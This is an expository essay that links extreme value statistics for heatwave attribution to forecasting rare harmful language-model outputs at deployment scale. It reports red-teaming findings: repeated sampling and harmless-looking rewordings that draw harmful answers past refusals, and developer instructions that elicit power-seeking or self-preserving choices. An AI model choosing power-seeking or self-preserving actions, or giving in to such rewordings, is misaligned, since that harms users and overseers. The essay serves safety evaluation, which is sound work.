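T is global mean temperature, smoothed over several years, and α is how much local extremes warm for each degree of global warming. In the standard version, which *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) sets out, the scale and shape stay constant. The probability ratio is the event's probability in today's climate divided by its probability in a cooler one. With a shape of −0.2 in the example above, 35°C has a return period of 85 years. Raising the location by 2°C shortens that to about nine years, so the probability ratio is about 9.

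In June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke records by several degrees. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, studied the hottest day of each year since 1950, averaged over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. The 2021 value was 39.7°C, and the previous record was 34.0°C. They tried three ways of handling the 2021 value in their analysis.

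| Treatment of 2021 | Fitted shape | Return period of 39.7°C in today's climate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | About −0.4 | None, because the upper limit is 35.5°C, give or take 1.3°C |
| Leave it out, but reject any fit that makes it impossible | About −0.2 | At least 10,000 years |
| Include it | About −0.2 | About 1,000 years, and at least 100 |

The first fit described all the earlier years very well but ruled out the heatwave that followed. Philip and colleagues found none of the three fits fully satisfactory and used the last. It gave a probability ratio of 390 (95% range 3.2 to infinity) and a temperature increase of 3.1°C (range 1.2 to 4.8°C). They then combined this with results from 21 climate models, using each model's own 1,000-year event instead of 39.7°C. They finally estimated that climate change had made the heatwave at least 150 times as likely and about 2.0°C hotter (range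 1.2 to 2.8°C).

The change in temperature is more dependable than the probability ratio. When only the location parameter increases, every return level rises by the same amount, whatever the shape parameter. The probability ratio depends on the shape parameter, and it becomes infinite if the event lies above the upper limit of the cooler climate's distribution.

All this assumes that the 2021 heatwave was a very unlikely event from the same distribution as earlier heatwaves. Philip and colleagues also considered that unusual feedbacks may have amplified it, in which case earlier heatwaves would be a poor guide. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) examines whether the statistical assumptions were wrong, using a more flexible model that accounts for how heat in neighbouring places varies together.

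α can mislead too. Sherman and colleagues applied the standard fit to a climate simulation with no human influence and still found a strong link between global temperature and Australian heat extremes. The reason was internal variability such as El Niño, which slightly warms the globe and can strongly affect heat in Australia. This weakens attribution from observations alone, though World Weather Attribution, the research group whose method they examined, also requires evidence from climate models.

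Models and observations can give very different estimates of how much more likely warming has made extreme heat, partly because models miss some of the regional trends. *Climate change increases heat health risks from 2026's May and June heatwaves* (2026) reports that, according to temperature data, nights as warm as those in the two heatwaves would have been essentially impossible without human-caused warming. In climate models, that warming made such heatwaves only 3 to 7 times as likely. World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026) estimates that the daytime heat of June 2026 would have been about a tenth as likely in 2003.

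The scale may also change as the world warms. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) lets it vary and finds that in one region extremes became hotter but less variable. The standard model keeps the scale fixed, so it would not capture the drop in variability.

Some emulators now estimate tails directly from global mean temperature. *GEN²* (Wang, Barthel Sorensen and Sapsis, 2025) describes one trained on a single simulation of a high-emissions future. In three scenarios it had not seen, its error was below 0.5°C when estimating the temperature that is exceeded 2.5% of the time. That is encouraging for moderate extremes, but a temperature exceeded about nine days a year is far less extreme than a 1,000-year heatwave. The three scenarios also had lower emissions than the training scenario, so they did not test extrapolation to higher emissions.

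### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to predict risk at the larger scale from the smaller test. For each query they measured the elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model's response shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a harmful request when tested once may still have a p of one in a million, so measuring p gives information about risk even when the test produces no failures.

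They turned each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p, and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

The upper tail of a Gumbel distribution has this form, so the method in effect fixes the shape parameter at zero. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives a forecast for the worst of n queries, so −log p for the worst query falls as a power of n. If the worst of 100 queries has a p of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000, −log p has fallen by a third, and it should fall by a third again each time n grows tenfold. The forecast for p is then 0.2% at 10,000 queries, 1.7% at 100,000 and 6.5% at a million.

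Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 harmful requests. In the main test, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared the method with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, using their mean and standard deviation. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

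| Forecast | Extreme value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| p for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad response to all the queries together | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute errors for the worst query were below two percentage points. The average error for the worst query fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

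In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful response, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled 100 to 500 full responses per query, the average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The researchers also tested whether instructions from app developers could lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. On questions where no instruction in the small test had raised the probability of such an action above one half, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline, so the method's advantage was smaller where a developer would most need a forecast.

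Many queries together can pose a large risk even if no single query, including the worst, looks risky. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response is 63%.

### Kinds of query that the test lacks

A forecast that extends a straight line through the highest test scores can miss a type of prompt that never appeared in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a type that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none of that type, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about a hundred.

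They split the forecast's error into three main parts:

- **Noise from the small test.** This usually makes the forecast too high, because the standard way of plotting the top scores tends to make the line too steep. It may explain why Jones's forecasts were more often too high than too low.
- **Curvature of the tail.** If scores rise faster than the line as queries get rarer, the forecast is too low. If they rise more slowly, it is too high.
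- **Missing kinds of query.** These make the forecast too low.

The forecast risk that a response would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The test used real user prompts that one data set had marked as toxic. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest risk among 2,050 others. Because the test used a single data set and measured a single word, the result may not apply to more serious failures. But it shows that developers cannot rely on Jones's tendency to overestimate as a safety margin.

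The Pacific Northwest fit failed in a similar way, matching the available data but missing an event far outside their range. A heatwave amplified by unusual feedbacks would be the climate equivalent of a new kind of prompt.

### Measuring very low success rates

Repeated sampling can reveal progress before a benchmark score changes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, developed PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts.

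The estimates are rough for a single question. With r = 1, the estimate for a model with a true success rate of one in 1,000 would average about seven in 1,000, because occasional early successes produce very high estimates. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias but needs at least two successes.

Hu and colleagues used this formula to relate the success rate to model size:

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

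In the formula, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. The formula was fitted separately to each question, with help from the loss on questions that were too hard for the small models. Fits to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters were used to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion.

| Task | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, first model series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
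| Programming, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Guessing films from emoji | 0.31% | 0.26% |

The first result is very close, but probably by luck, given the 19% error on the last task. The large model also had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest of the small models. On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns, success rates grew faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The method also does not suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides small improvements.

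Later work has examined how success grows when a model gets k attempts at each problem. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines the result, pass@k, as follows:

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − p)^k

The average of p, the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, is a poor guide to pass@k. Suppose one model has a 10% chance on every problem, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 10% with one attempt per problem. With 50 attempts per problem, the first scores over 99%, while the second still scores 10%.

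The failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average failure rate across many problems often falls only as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this happens only if there are enough very hard problems, meaning that the share of problems whose chance of success on a single attempt, p, is near 0 follows a power law in p. A forecast for many attempts therefore depends on the tail of hard problems, much as a forecast of misuse depends on the tail of dangerous queries.

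Measuring how often a model gives a rare harmful response takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number needed by altering a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful responses more often. They weighted each harmful response by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. If a response is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of a response. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters and relies on another model to judge which responses are harmful.

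Their results also show how much a single test can miss. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely response to each. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

### Repeated queries, new users and new models

Forecasts for the worst of n queries usually assume that the queries are independent. If F is the share of queries with a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n exceeds it is 1 − F^n. With F = 99.9% and 1,000 independent queries, the chance is 63%. If the 1,000 queries are instead 100 groups of ten near-copies, the chance falls to about 10%, but any failure then occurs ten times. Days within a heatwave are dependent in the same way, which is one reason to analyse only the hottest day of each year.

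Angell and colleagues tested this formula on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests. They used a random 30% to forecast the worst case in the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But this is easier than forecasting how a model will handle requests on new topics, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. The second group was also only 2.3 times as large as the first.

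Users also change how they query a model. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, but they warn that attackers may adapt to a model. In one of Angell's examples, a harmless-looking rewording of a request raised the estimated chance of a harmful response from about five in a trillion to more than one in a thousand. In an experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack more than quadrupled the squared forecast error. Developers could reduce this problem by updating the forecast with real queries after release, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

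How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. Philip and colleagues used 72 years of data to estimate a return period of about 1,000 years, a factor of 14. Jones and colleagues tested their method at up to 900 times the number of test queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale. Their errors did not clearly grow between 10,000 and 90,000 queries, but that range is too short to show whether the method would work at a billion.

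Jones's line describes the effect of putting more queries to the same model, while PassUntil's describes the effect of putting the same questions to a larger model. Both lines are straight on the scale of log(−log p), but neither forecasts the worst response that a future model will give to a billion queries. Researchers could combine the two approaches, although no source cited here does so. They could put the same queries to several generations of models, fit the tail for each, and let its location parameter depend on loss or a capability index, as attribution studies let the location parameter for heatwaves depend on global mean temperature.

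This would work only if the tail kept roughly the same scale and shape from one model to the next, but training can change both. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned a small model instructed to keep a password secret, to make its worst failures easier to forecast. The highest probability of revealing the password fell by about 44 orders of magnitude. The model's predictions changed by only about 0.006 on a standard measure in the same units as loss, so a forecast based on average loss would have missed almost all of the improvement.
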